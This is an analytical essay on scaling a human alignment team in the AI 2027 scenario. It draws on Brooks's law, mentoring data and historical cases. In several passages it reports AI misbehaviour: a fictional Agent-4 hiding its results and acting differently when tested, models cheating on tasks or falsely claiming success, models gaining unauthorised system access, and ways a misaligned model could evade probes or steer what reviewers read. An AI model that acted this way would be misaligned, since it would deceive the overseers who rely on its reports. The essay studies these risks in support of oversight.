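MATS scholars needed ten weeks to build momentum and six months to produce a paper. The ten weeks are a better guide for OpenBrain, because its newcomers don't need to publish, and review and rewriting account for part of the time a paper takes. Agent-3 could also shorten the experiments. If newcomers arrived at the start of December and took ten weeks, they would be ready in mid-February, about two months before AI 2027's alignment researchers can no longer keep up with their own models.

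### Staff moved within the company

OpenBrain could reassign its own people faster than it could bring in outsiders. The silo's 140 capabilities staff already have clearances, computer accounts and colleagues who answer their messages. They also know the training process better than outsiders would. But they lack experience with the research problem, and some built the system they would be investigating.

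According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team concluded in early April 2026 that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their previous jobs, and most teams had met them by early summer.

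Two or three months is an upper limit on ramp-up time because it includes the work itself. Anthropic says it cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights and customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and retired old infrastructure. It gives no figures for how productive the 150 engineers were in their first weeks. They had some big advantages, since they were doing engineering in a company they knew, and anyone could check whether a cluster still allowed outgoing traffic.

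On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, through a badly configured environment run by another company. Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute, but admits that the spring's work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Moving 150 people got a long list of known jobs done, but noticing that something was missing from the list took a different kind of expertise, or perhaps just more time.

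A second project at Anthropic that spring was closer to alignment research. The company had found that defects in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, were teaching models to cheat. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month. While specialist teams rebuilt the system, the people who had built the environments tested and fixed them. Over 10% of the environments turned out to have problems.

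The month's freeze is good evidence that existing staff can do useful safety work immediately when they are repairing things they made. But Anthropic later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training too long. The company suspects that such lapses contributed to the July incidents. This is the mistake to worry about at OpenBrain, because the evidence against Agent-4 consists largely of anomalies that could be false alarms. The 140 could search the training records and build whatever the investigators ask for within days, but it would be unwise to let them decide which anomalies matter.

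### What it costs to teach the newcomers

Fred Brooks, a computer scientist who managed a large software project at IBM, claimed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. According to *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law* (2019), one of his reasons is that newcomers must learn the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan of work from the people already doing the job. The team produces less while it teaches them, and it also has to fix their mistakes.

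OpenBrain's ten alignment insiders each work 40 hours a week, or 400 hours in total. If forty newcomers each need five hours of an insider's time a week, teaching them takes 200 hours, half of the insiders' time. The team then loses the output of five insiders. The expansion therefore increases total output only if the forty newcomers together produce more than five insiders would, or an average of more than 12.5% of an insider's output each.

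The threshold is the teaching hours per newcomer divided by 40, so it doesn't depend on how many newcomers there are. The number of newcomers determines how much time the insiders have left after teaching. In the table, the team's output without newcomers is 10, which equals the output of ten insiders working full-time.

| Teaching per newcomer per week | Share of insiders' time | Output needed to break even | Team output if newcomers average 10% | Team output if newcomers average 25% |
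|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 20% | 5% | 12 | 18 |
| 3 hours | 30% | 7.5% | 11 | 17 |
| 5 hours | 50% | 12.5% | 9 | 15 |
| 8 hours | 80% | 20% | 6 | 12 |
| 10 hours | 100% | 25% | 4 | 10 |

The best evidence on teaching hours comes from the winter 2023–24 MATS programme. Mentors spent a median of 2.0 hours a week communicating with each scholar, and an average of 3.0. Even at those hours, 95% of mentors said that taking on another scholar would have slowed their own projects.

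OpenBrain's newcomers would probably need more help than the two or three hours a week in the MATS figure. That figure is an average over the whole programme, and people usually have the most questions at the start. It leaves out the help scholars got from one another and from research managers, the MATS staff who met most of them to discuss their projects. MATS scholars also didn't have to learn a secretive company's systems. But some of the two or three hours may have been group meetings, which would lower the time spent per scholar. Five hours a week is a fair estimate for the first month, and eight would not be surprising in the first week.

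The newcomers' output is harder to estimate because nobody has measured it in alignment research. If it rises steadily from zero to an insider's level over the ramp-up time, their average output over the first four weeks, as a fraction of an insider's, is two divided by the ramp-up time in weeks. The ramp-up times in the next table come from the studies of software engineers.

| Ramp-up time | Who took about this long | Average output in weeks 1–4 | Most teaching that pays in weeks 1–4 | Weeks to repay five hours of teaching a week |
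|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | An experienced developer | 25% | 10 hours a week | 2 |
| 14 weeks | The best new hires in the case study | 14% | 5.7 hours a week | 3.5 |
| 24 weeks | The slowest of the middle group | 8% | 3.3 hours a week | 6 |
| 52 weeks | Developers in a large project | 4% | 1.5 hours a week | 13 |

Established alignment researchers probably belong in the top row, given what METR's and Redwood's staff managed in three or four weeks. With five hours of teaching a week, forty of them would raise the team's output from 10 to 15 in the first month. That gain would be worth having in an emergency, but it is far short of the fivefold growth in expertise that AI 2027 describes. Machine-learning researchers who are new to alignment belong in the third row at best, and in their first month the team's output would fall from 10 to about 8.

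The net effect of moving existing staff is harder to estimate. They need almost no teaching about tools, so two hours a week may be enough, and any output above 5% would then outweigh the time spent teaching them. Anthropic's experience suggests they would easily exceed that on well-defined tasks.

These estimates are too optimistic because they treat all of an insider's hours as equal. OpenBrain is shortest of insiders' time for judging results, and teaching takes up that time. A newcomer who produces many experiments but no trustworthy judgements gives the insiders more to check, so to break even a newcomer has to supply 12.5% of an insider's judgement. Longer working weeks would help a little. If everyone worked 60 hours, the five hours of teaching per newcomer would take a third of the insiders' time, and newcomers would break even at about 8%.

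OpenBrain could save more time by having its capabilities staff do some of the teaching. Any of the 140 can explain the logs and the tools, and even if they shared all 200 weekly hours of teaching, each would spend less than an hour and a half on it. The ten alignment insiders would then only have to explain the research problem, most of which established researchers already know. Research managers help less. The median MATS mentor said that having one saved four hours over the whole ten weeks, although most mentors wanted to keep theirs.

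The second intake has more time to make up for the hours spent teaching it. If 200 newcomers arrive at the start of December, 50 people can teach them, again four newcomers per teacher, although forty of the teachers will have been there for only two months. If each newcomer needs five hours of teaching a week until the beginning of April, and ramp-up takes 24 weeks, the 200 would add as much work over those four months as 46 full-time established researchers, after subtracting the time spent teaching them. With a 52-week ramp-up, they would add as much work as eight. Both figures leave out the time that 250 people would spend coordinating.

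## Organising a team that grows fivefold in weeks

As a team grows, its members spend more of each week coordinating with one another, on top of the hours that insiders spend teaching newcomers. Brooks thought coordination was the worse burden. *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), his book of essays on software projects, draws on his work at IBM on OS/360, a very large operating system.

### Brooks's argument

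Brooks criticised managers for estimating software work in person-months, as if ten people could do in one month what one person does in ten. That works for picking cotton, where the pickers don't need to talk to one another, but adding people cannot shorten a pregnancy. Software falls between the two because newcomers need training, the people doing the work have to keep in touch, and some steps cannot start until others finish.

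In his example, three people have a job that should take 12 person-months, so they plan to finish in four months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one, which leaves nine person-months and two months to do them. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so the team completes only two person-months of work. Five trained people then have one month to do seven person-months of work.

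Seven person-months of work would take five people 1.4 months, so they would finish 4.4 months into the project, compared with five months for the original three people. Training alone therefore doesn't make the project later in Brooks's example. He argued that the manager must also divide the work again, which wastes some of what the team has done and lengthens testing. This would have to add three person-months of work, a quarter of the original job, to cancel the gain.

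Brooks called his own law an outrageous oversimplification. In the same passage, quoted on the programming blog akos.ma, he wrote that the largest useful number of people depends on the number of independent subtasks. By that reasoning, how many people OpenBrain could usefully add depends on how much of alignment research consists of such subtasks.

### Links between people

If everyone in a group of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, the number of pairs is n(n−1)/2. *Sociology in Software Engineering* (Caulfield, Kohli and Maj, 2004) uses this formula as the starting point for a simulation of a small project, in which each pair of developers who need to coordinate spends an hour a week doing so. The table applies that hour, and an alternative of 15 minutes, to teams in which every pair has to coordinate and everyone works 40 hours a week.

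| People | Pairs | Hours left for the team's own work, one hour per pair | Hours left, 15 minutes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 310 | 378 |
| 20 | 190 | 420 | 705 |
| 50 | 1,225 | None | 1,388 |
| 80 | 3,160 | None | 1,620 |
| 300 | 44,850 | None | None |

With an hour per pair, the team gets the most done with about 20 people, and at 41 nobody has any time left for research. With 15 minutes per pair, the best size is about 80. OpenBrain's first intake, from ten people to fifty, would then let the team do 3.7 times as much work, but the second would bring research to a halt.

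Real organisations avoid this by dividing into groups. Fifty people in ten groups of five have 100 pairs inside the groups and another 45 between the ten group leaders, or 145 in total instead of 1,225. Three hundred people in thirty groups of ten have 1,785 instead of 44,850. At an hour a week per pair, each of the thirty leaders would spend nine hours with their own group and 29 with the other leaders, so the project would need another layer of management.

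Dividing a team can also keep what one group learns from reaching the others. Two groups can run the same experiment without knowing it, or solve two halves of a problem in ways that don't fit together. In alignment research, a worse possibility is that each group has one piece of evidence and dismisses it. The case against Agent-4 in AI 2027 depended on combining the noise experiments with the probe results. Ten people who share a corridor would probably make that connection, but in a team of 250 people in 25 groups, the probe specialists may never hear about the noise experiments.

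Some kinds of communication take much less time than pairwise conversation. A weekly seminar takes an hour of each person's time whether fifty or 300 people attend, and one well-kept record of experiments can replace hundreds of questions. Neither will help newcomers much unless it exists before they arrive, and the insiders who would have to write the record are the busiest people at the lab.

A note in *The Mythical Man-Month* cites Victor Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories, who estimated that a large project could add about 30% to its staff each year, and that faster growth would strain the informal structure people use to communicate. OpenBrain's alignment team grows by 400% in a month. Vyssotsky's estimate was for large projects, and a team of ten can double without much formality. But a team of fifty that grows to 250 in December is closer to the case he described.

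### Tests of Brooks's law

Most tests of the law are computer simulations, because companies don't run the same project twice with different staffing. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick built the best-known one in the 1980s and used it to study how companies estimate software projects (Abdel-Hamid and Madnick, 1987). It models a project as stocks and flows, with people joining, learning, making mistakes and leaving. In *The dynamics of software project staffing*, Abdel-Hamid (1989) applied it to the staffing of a real project to find out how far people and months were interchangeable.

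His answer depended on how much time was left. Jia, Fan and Lu (2007), in *System Dynamics Modeling for Overtime Management Strategy of Software Project*, summarise it as a rule. The manager compares the time remaining with the time it takes to hire people plus the time it takes them to settle in. If the time remaining is more than 1.5 times that sum, the manager should hire. If it is less than 0.3 times the sum, the manager should stop hiring and move the deadline. In between, the manager should do some hiring and also move the deadline.

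We can try the rule on OpenBrain, using the ramp-up times from the previous section and guesses for how long recruiting and vetting take.

| Decision | Time remaining | Hiring plus settling in | Ratio | Abdel-Hamid's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First intake, to help before April 2028 | 26 weeks | 3 + 8 weeks | 2.4 | Hire |
| First intake, to help before Safer-1 is ready | 4 weeks | 3 + 8 weeks | 0.4 | Hire some, and move the deadline |
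| Second intake, to help before April 2028 | 21 weeks | 4 + 24 weeks | 0.8 | Hire some, and move the deadline |
| Second intake, if settling in takes a year | 21 weeks | 4 + 52 weeks | 0.4 | Hire some, and move the deadline |

The first intake makes sense if it is meant to help over six months. In three of the four cases the advice includes moving the deadline, which OpenBrain cannot do while DeepCent keeps racing. The thresholds come from simulating one kind of software project, so they are a rough guide at best.

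Other simulations give similar results. In *Brooks' Law Revisited*, Hsia, Hsu and Kung (1999) found that adding people to a late project always raised its cost but delayed it only when enough of the tasks had to be done in sequence. They also found that each project has a cut-off date, and that the effect of adding people depends on whether they arrive before it.

Caulfield and colleagues simulated eight developers on a project that standard estimating methods put at about 12 months. New hires worked at half capacity and took six months to become fully productive, and developers coordinated only with the colleagues they needed. The project took just over 24 months. When the manager hired four more people after the eighth month, it finished only slightly earlier, and doubling the team saved only about another month. Caulfield and colleagues concluded that adding people to a late project may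 not delay it further but will help only marginally.

All these results depend on assumptions that the researchers chose, especially about how long newcomers take to settle in, so records of real projects are a useful check. QSM, a company that sells software for estimating projects, looked at large projects in its own database. It reports that projects with large teams did not take notably longer than average, and that extra staff sped up smaller projects a little, but that the bigger teams cost more and produced more defects. QSM has an interest in showing that its data are useful, but no obvious reason to favour this result. A 2019 post in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing society's magazine, argues that extra staff can shorten a project by at most about a quarter. On that limit, a project that would take ten people eight months could not be finished in under six, however many people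 joined.

Steve McConnell, a writer on software management, challenged Brooks's law directly in *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999). He argued that managers usually don't know how late a project is. A team that thinks it is three weeks from the end may be six months away, which is long enough for new people to learn the job. People then blame the newcomers for a delay that began with a bad estimate. He also thought Brooks's month of training was absurdly long, since three people could hardly have done enough in two months to need a month to explain it.

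McConnell's argument partly supports OpenBrain's decision to add researchers, because nobody knows how far alignment research is from a solution, and a team that refused help because it expected to finish soon could well regret it. But his case for adding people relies on the project continuing until the newcomers are useful. A software project can run past its deadline, while OpenBrain's outside researchers have only until about April 2028.

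McConnell and the simulations agree that extra staff help when they join early in the work, their tasks can be done separately, and the team has good records of what it has already done. The first intake has the advantage of joining earlier than the second, but neither can count on good records, because Agent-4 had been hiding its results and handling much of the company's daily work.

### Diminishing returns to parallel research

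Even a perfectly organised team gets less from its fiftieth researcher than from its tenth, because researchers duplicate one another's work, share the same equipment, and pursue the best ideas first. Economists who study growth model this by making output proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers. Doubling the researchers doubles output if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

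Paul Romer's 1990 growth model set the exponent λ to one. In 1995, Charles Jones allowed it to be lower to account for duplicated research. According to a 1993 review by Samuel Kortum, studies comparing companies' research spending with their patents have mostly put the exponent between 0.1 and 0.6. Patents are a poor measure of ideas, and the companies in these studies kept secrets from one another, so they duplicated more work than the members of one team would.

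The numbers in AI 2027 also imply a value for λ. OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4, at 50 times human speed, do as much thinking as 15 million people. Research goes about 50 times faster than it would with humans alone. Compared with a company of 1,000 human researchers, OpenBrain has 15,000 times as much labour and makes progress 50 times as fast, so λ is about 0.41. With a baseline of 5,000 researchers it would be 0.49, and with the silo's 140 capabilities staff it would be 0.34.

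This is a crude way to estimate λ. It treats a fast thinker as equivalent to many slow ones and ignores that each copy of Agent-4 is better at research than any human. It also measures capabilities research, for which, according to AI 2027, OpenBrain is short of computing power for experiments. But human newcomers will compete for the same machines, so that shortage is a reason to take the estimate seriously.

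| λ | Output of 50 researchers, compared with 10 | Output of 250 researchers, compared with 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.4 | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 5 times |
| 0.75 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 1 | 5 times | 25 times |

With λ at 0.5, five times the people give about 2.2 times the output. On average, each of the forty newcomers adds 31% of what one of the original ten produced. Each of the next 200 adds 14%, even if they are all fully trained and equally able. That is barely above the 12.5% a newcomer must produce to make up for the five hours a week an insider spends teaching them.

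Newcomers are not fully trained, so the two effects combine. If forty established researchers raise the team's labour from 10 to 15 in the first month, as in the mentoring calculation, output rises by only 22%. Output rises by 39% if the second intake adds the equivalent of 46 established researchers to a team of fifty, and by 8% if it adds the equivalent of eight.

There is a decent argument that λ is higher in alignment than in most fields. Ten people cannot have tried many of the ideas, so forty more are unlikely to duplicate one another's work, and newcomers from different schools of thought would want to pursue different ideas anyway. That supports a value near one for the first intake, if computing power is available. The argument is weaker for the second intake, which joins a team already pursuing dozens of ideas.

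### What can be done in parallel

Questioning frozen copies of Agent-4 is easy to divide among many people. Each copy is isolated, so one interpretability expert can question last week's version while another questions the version from two weeks ago. They have to agree on the questions beforehand and compare the answers afterwards, but they can work alone in between. Forty people could probably do the work nearly four times as fast as ten, as long as someone keeps track of which answers contradict one another.

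The enlarged team's "dozens of research agendas in parallel" also look like independent subtasks. A group training lie detectors has little need for daily contact with a group studying whether a model's written reasoning matches its real reasoning. By Brooks's account, a manager can safely add people to this kind of work.

The groups run into difficulty when they have to produce something together. OpenBrain trains one replacement for Agent-4, and every important research agenda has to fit into that training run. The work then becomes sequential, because the researchers use Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which works on Safer-3, which designs Safer-4. Extra people can shorten the thinking between these steps, but they cannot make the steps overlap, because nobody can test a training method on a model that does not exist yet.

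Computing power limits how many agendas can run at once. Suppose two people can run an agenda with the help of AI systems. Ten people can then pursue five agendas, and fifty can pursue 25. If alignment gets 1% of OpenBrain's computing power, five agendas would get 0.2% each and 25 would get 0.04% each. If alignment's share rises to 40%, each of the 25 gets 1.6%, eight times what each of the original five had. So hiring people and giving alignment more computing power only make sense together. In November OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power also rises from 20% to 50%, so there is more to share when the second intake arrives.

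The groups also share clusters, software for running experiments, and the few people who know why something broke. A queue for any of these slows all 25 agendas at once.

N^λ leaves out one benefit of having many agendas. If the aim is to find a single method that works, trying more methods raises the chance that at least one does. If each agenda independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 23% with five agendas and 72% with 25. On these assumptions, the first intake could make a large difference even if most of its members achieve nothing.

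But OpenBrain also has to recognise the method that works. Suppose that one in ten of the failed agendas looks like a success, and that the leadership picks at random among those that look successful. The chance of choosing a real solution is then 19% with five agendas and 34% with 25. Going beyond 25 hardly helps, because only about a third of the promising results are genuine however many there are. If the error rate fell from one in ten to one in fifty, the chance with 25 agendas would rise to about 60%, so a better way to tell good results from bad would help more than another 200 people.

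DeepCent fails when it chooses badly among the strategies that hundreds of experts propose. OpenBrain's enlarged team argues vigorously about its agendas and gives one the most resources. The argument is useful only if somebody can settle it, and a committee of fifty experts from rival schools may take longer than ten colleagues would.

### Los Alamos in August 1944

The wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos first planned to build its plutonium bomb as a gun that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. In the spring of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium made in a reactor gave off far more stray neutrons than the earliest samples had. The neutrons would set off the reaction before the pieces had come together, and no gun could fire fast enough to prevent it. In July the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, abandoned the plutonium gun.

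The alternative was implosion, which uses explosives to crush a plutonium core from all sides. Seth Neddermeyer had started work on it in 1943 with a handful of people. The effort had grown, but many colleagues doubted that the explosion could ever be even enough. In August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion. He created one division under the physicist Robert Bacher to study the behaviour of the core, and another under the chemist George Kistiakowsky to develop the explosives. A smaller group continued work on the uranium gun, which still worked.

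Kistiakowsky's division grew to roughly 600 people by the following spring, and the whole laboratory's staff about doubled within a year. Many of the newcomers were young soldiers with some technical training. The British scientists who had arrived over the previous months also worked on implosion. On 16 July 1945, eleven months after the reorganisation, the laboratory successfully tested a plutonium bomb.

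Oppenheimer could add people quickly partly because many of them were physicists moving from other projects. They had already been cleared, knew their colleagues and understood what the bomb had to do. He also insisted on a weekly colloquium where scientific staff could hear about one another's problems, although General Groves would have preferred to keep their work separate. The colloquium was a simple way to spread information through a laboratory that had grown too large for everyone to talk to one another.

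The work was also easy to divide. Several groups measured the same implosions by different methods. One took X-ray pictures, another put a strongly radioactive source at the centre and recorded how the radiation changed as the surrounding metal was squeezed, and others used magnetic fields or electrical contacts. No group had to wait for the others, and when their results agreed, the laboratory could trust them. The soldiers could cast and machine explosives without understanding the physics.

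At the end of February 1945, Oppenheimer and Groves narrowed the parallel work to one design, though some of its parts were unproven. A committee then took charge of the schedule. After that, the pace depended on the supply of explosive lenses and plutonium. The plutonium came from reactors in Washington State, and more physicists would not have produced it any sooner.

OpenBrain's position in October resembles this in several ways. A central plan has failed, a neglected alternative needs many more people, and a scarce resource limits how fast they can work. But OpenBrain is expected to do in three months what took Los Alamos eleven, and the AI it studies can mislead it. Los Alamos could see uneven implosions on film, whereas Agent-4 recognises when it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. Los Alamos could also have recovered from a failed bomb test, though it would have lost scarce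 plutonium and some months. According to AI 2027, the alignment team has "just one shot to get this right" with Safer-4.

### The repair of HealthCare.gov

A much smaller group rescued HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The site failed as soon as it opened on 1 October 2013, and only six people enrolled that day. The government had hired dozens of contractors to build it, but none was clearly responsible for making the whole system work.

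From mid-October, the government's chief technology officer, Todd Park, brought in a handful of outside engineers, including Mikey Dickerson, who was on leave from Google. The White House put Jeffrey Zients, a businessman and former budget official, in charge of the repair, and he promised the site would work for most users by the end of November. One contractor, QSSI, took responsibility for coordinating the others.

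The outsiders found that nobody was measuring how the site performed, so they set up monitoring that showed where it was slow. An early change, storing the results of frequent database queries, cut page load times from about eight seconds to two. Dickerson ran two meetings a day, seven days a week, and allowed only the people who knew most about a problem to speak, whatever their rank. The meetings dealt with whatever could cause trouble in the next day or two.

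On 1 December the government reported that it had made more than 400 fixes. Pages loaded in under a second, errors had fallen from 6% of requests to under 1%, and the site could handle 50,000 people at a time. About 27,000 people had chosen a plan through the site in October. By the end of December the total was almost 1.2 million.

This case fits McConnell's argument better than it fits the idea of an exception to Brooks's law, even though outsiders joined a late project and it finished sooner. The project had been badly tracked, so nobody knew how much work remained, and the newcomers began by finding out. They also added very little to the headcount, so coordinating with them took almost no extra effort. Hundreds of contractors' staff were already there to write code, and a few experienced people with White House backing could redirect them.

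For OpenBrain, the case supports bringing in a few senior people with authority before bringing in hundreds. They could arrive in days and work through the company's existing AI systems and staff. A group that small would do less to widen the range of ideas, which is part of the reason for bringing in outsiders in AI 2027. But even five people from different schools of thought could challenge a consensus among ten.

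Dickerson's group knew what a working website looked like because its members had run larger ones, and monitoring showed within hours whether a fix had made the pages load faster. OpenBrain has no equivalent measure of alignment. If its probes raise fewer alarms, the new model may have better goals, or it may have learned to hide its plans from the probes. Meeting twice a day would help the team respond quickly to such numbers, but it wouldn't help them work out which explanation was true.

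## What human researchers add when AI does most of the research

Human researchers do only a small part of the work in the slowdown ending. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, hundreds of top researchers would need many years without AI to do what the AI systems do in months. The AI systems run the experiments and write them up, while the people read the reports and safety cases, argue with one another, and decide what to do next. The case for hiring more people depends on whether they would improve those decisions.

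### Why an untrusted AI can't judge its own work

OpenBrain's alignment researchers have to judge every result themselves, because Agent-3 might approve a method that only seems to work. For example, a new way to train honest models might produce models that merely pass honesty tests. Asking Agent-3 whether the method works helps only if Agent-3 judges well and reports honestly, and OpenBrain isn't sure of either. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that trusting Agent-3's research too much helped get the company into trouble.

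The problem would remain even if no AI were trying to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates crisp research tasks from fuzzy ones. Checking a mathematical proof is crisp, because experts agree on what counts as correct. Deciding what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a stronger one is fuzzy, and human judgement on such questions can be wrong in systematic ways. An AI trained on human approval learns to produce work that looks right to people, so the mistakes that remain are mostly those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

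Models already misreport some of their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can catch most of these errors today, but they will have less to check against as the research gets harder.

Researchers can also draw a wrong conclusion by combining results that are each sound. Suppose ten experiments all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If the errors would all come from the same doubtful assumption, the chance is 20%. Copies of one AI are likely to share assumptions, and a person who checked each report separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

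In the scenario, DeepCent is an example of a company that lacks this kind of judgement. Its strategy seems sound to everyone in the room but fails. The company wants a method that is quick to apply and barely reduces performance, along with tests that would reveal a failure, and hundreds of experts in China and the United States claim to have one. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that alignment is a young field with no agreed best practices, so almost any approach will have at least one expert who calls it safe, especially if it was that expert's idea.

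DeepCent therefore has plenty of proposals but too few people who can tell which ones are bad. More or better experts might not have saved it, though. The Chinese government, out of wishful thinking, orders the company to choose a quick method, and it could overrule a large team of experts as easily as a small one.

### How much fifty people can read

Agent-4's 300,000 copies, running 168 hours a week at 50 times human speed, do about 2.5 billion hours of human-speed thinking a week. Ten human reviewers working 40 hours each have 400 hours a week, and fifty have 2,000.

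With ten reviewers, each hour of human reading would have to cover 6.3 million hours of Agent-4's thinking. The first intake, which brings the team to fifty, would reduce that to about 1.3 million hours, and a team of 250 would reduce it to about 250,000, or 125 years of one person's full-time work. Much of this thinking concerns capabilities, which the alignment team doesn't need to check. But even if only 1% concerned alignment, each of the fifty reviewers would have to cover about 12,600 hours of thinking per hour of reading.

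The enlarged team spends more of its time on Safer-1. AI 2027 gives Safer-1's effect on the speed of AI research, but not the number of copies or their thinking speed. That effect isn't enough to work out the number of copies, because the speed of research also depends on computing power for experiments and the quality of the model's ideas.

If OpenBrain ran only 3,000 copies of Safer-1 at ten times human speed, they would do about five million hours of thinking a week. Fifty reviewers working 40-hour weeks would together have one hour for every 2,500 hours of that thinking. No plausible amount of hiring would let people follow all the research, so the value of extra readers depends on what they choose to read.

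### Choosing what to read

The AI systems write reports, so people don't have to read every thought. Suppose the systems write 10,000 alignment reports a week, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and reading one report carefully takes two hours. The reviewers pick reports at random. The table shows the chance that they find at least one of the ten flaws.

| Reviewers | Reports read | If readers notice every flaw | If readers notice half | If readers notice one in twenty |
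|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 18% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 65% | 40% | 5% |
| 250 | 5,000 | Over 99% | 94% | 22% |

More readers help a great deal if they are good at noticing flaws. But ten readers who each notice half the flaws catch more than fifty who each notice one in twenty, and one in twenty is realistic if the AI's remaining mistakes are the kind people tend to miss. OpenBrain would lose much of the benefit of a larger team if it hired people who couldn't recognise subtle errors.

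If people choose reports at random, a misaligned model can't predict which ones they will read. If the model prepares the reading list, it can leave out any report that would expose it. But random reading wastes time on minor results, so reviewers should also read whatever the next decision depends on. For Safer-2, that means the evidence that the new training method gives a model the goals in the Spec. Fifty reviewers could spend half their week on 25 such reports, giving each report 40 hours, and still read 500 others at random.

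Weaker AI systems can also do some of the searching. In the story, weaker models help the alignment team find the lies it uses to train its new lie detector. The companies already had lie detectors but ignored them because they raised so many false alarms.

Extra people would be very useful for following up such alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of 10,000 reports, reviewers have about 500 to check, which takes 1,000 hours at two hours each. Ten people working 400 hours a week between them would have to ignore most of the alarms, as the companies did. Fifty people could check them all in half a week, so on these assumptions the first intake makes an unreliable detector usable.

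Human readers can also use their time well by reading a model's reasoning, not just its reports. Safer-1's reasoning is less likely than a finished report to be polished for readers, because OpenBrain never trains the reasoning to look good. The team relies on this when it tests training methods for Safer-2.

### How AI and human researchers compared in 2026

AI systems can already beat experienced researchers at some alignment work if a test can score the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small model. The agents repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and received a score from a separate program.

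For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea, or when five agents each started from a different one. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

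The comparison favours the agents, because they saw their scores and could try again, while the researchers submitted an idea only once. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it is partly luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at the leading companies might have done better.

Another of their experiments is closer to OpenBrain's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

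These results suggest that forty newcomers would add little by proposing fixes for faults that OpenBrain can already measure. They would do better to look for faults that have no test and work out how to measure them. Agent-4's misalignment was a fault of this kind, because the model recognised tests and behaved well on them. Somebody also has to check how the agents earned their scores. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

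The agents did much worse on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of computing credits for the model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for the NeurIPS conference. On a six-point scale, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

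The agents did all the engineering without help. Their weakness was deciding what to do. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer repeatedly examined the drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections the human authors later made, but it mixed fatal objections with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and kept working on ideas a good researcher would have dropped.

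The original authors could tell which objections mattered most, and OpenBrain needs the same skill to interpret its anomalies. But they had spent months on their questions, while a newcomer in October would have had only days to study OpenBrain's. Two papers are also a small sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Agent-3 is much more capable than any of these, so the gap in judgement may be smaller by the time OpenBrain recruits.

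Software companies are already dealing with more AI output than their staff can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer wanted to double the number of code changes per engineer. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many human reviewers. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

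The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, so careful review grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers. To keep commenting on 39% of changes, the company would have needed nearly twice as many reviewers. This is evidence that adding reviewers leads to more careful reading. AI reviewers may not be a good substitute, since a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI review were no less likely to struggle to keep up.

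The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, so thinner review did no visible harm. The extra review may have been unnecessary, but He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects and problems that appear later. OpenBrain should worry more about missed problems, because a misaligned model may also do well on every measure while people check it less and less.

### Whether outsiders reduce groupthink

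The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" in the 1970s for the tendency of close-knit groups to value agreement over testing their own judgement. AI 2027 credits outsiders with reducing groupthink in both intakes. The ten original alignment researchers show little sign of it in October, since they have already concluded that Agent-4 is probably working against the company, while the company's leaders resist the idea. Outsiders might be more useful afterwards, when the team has to choose between research agendas.

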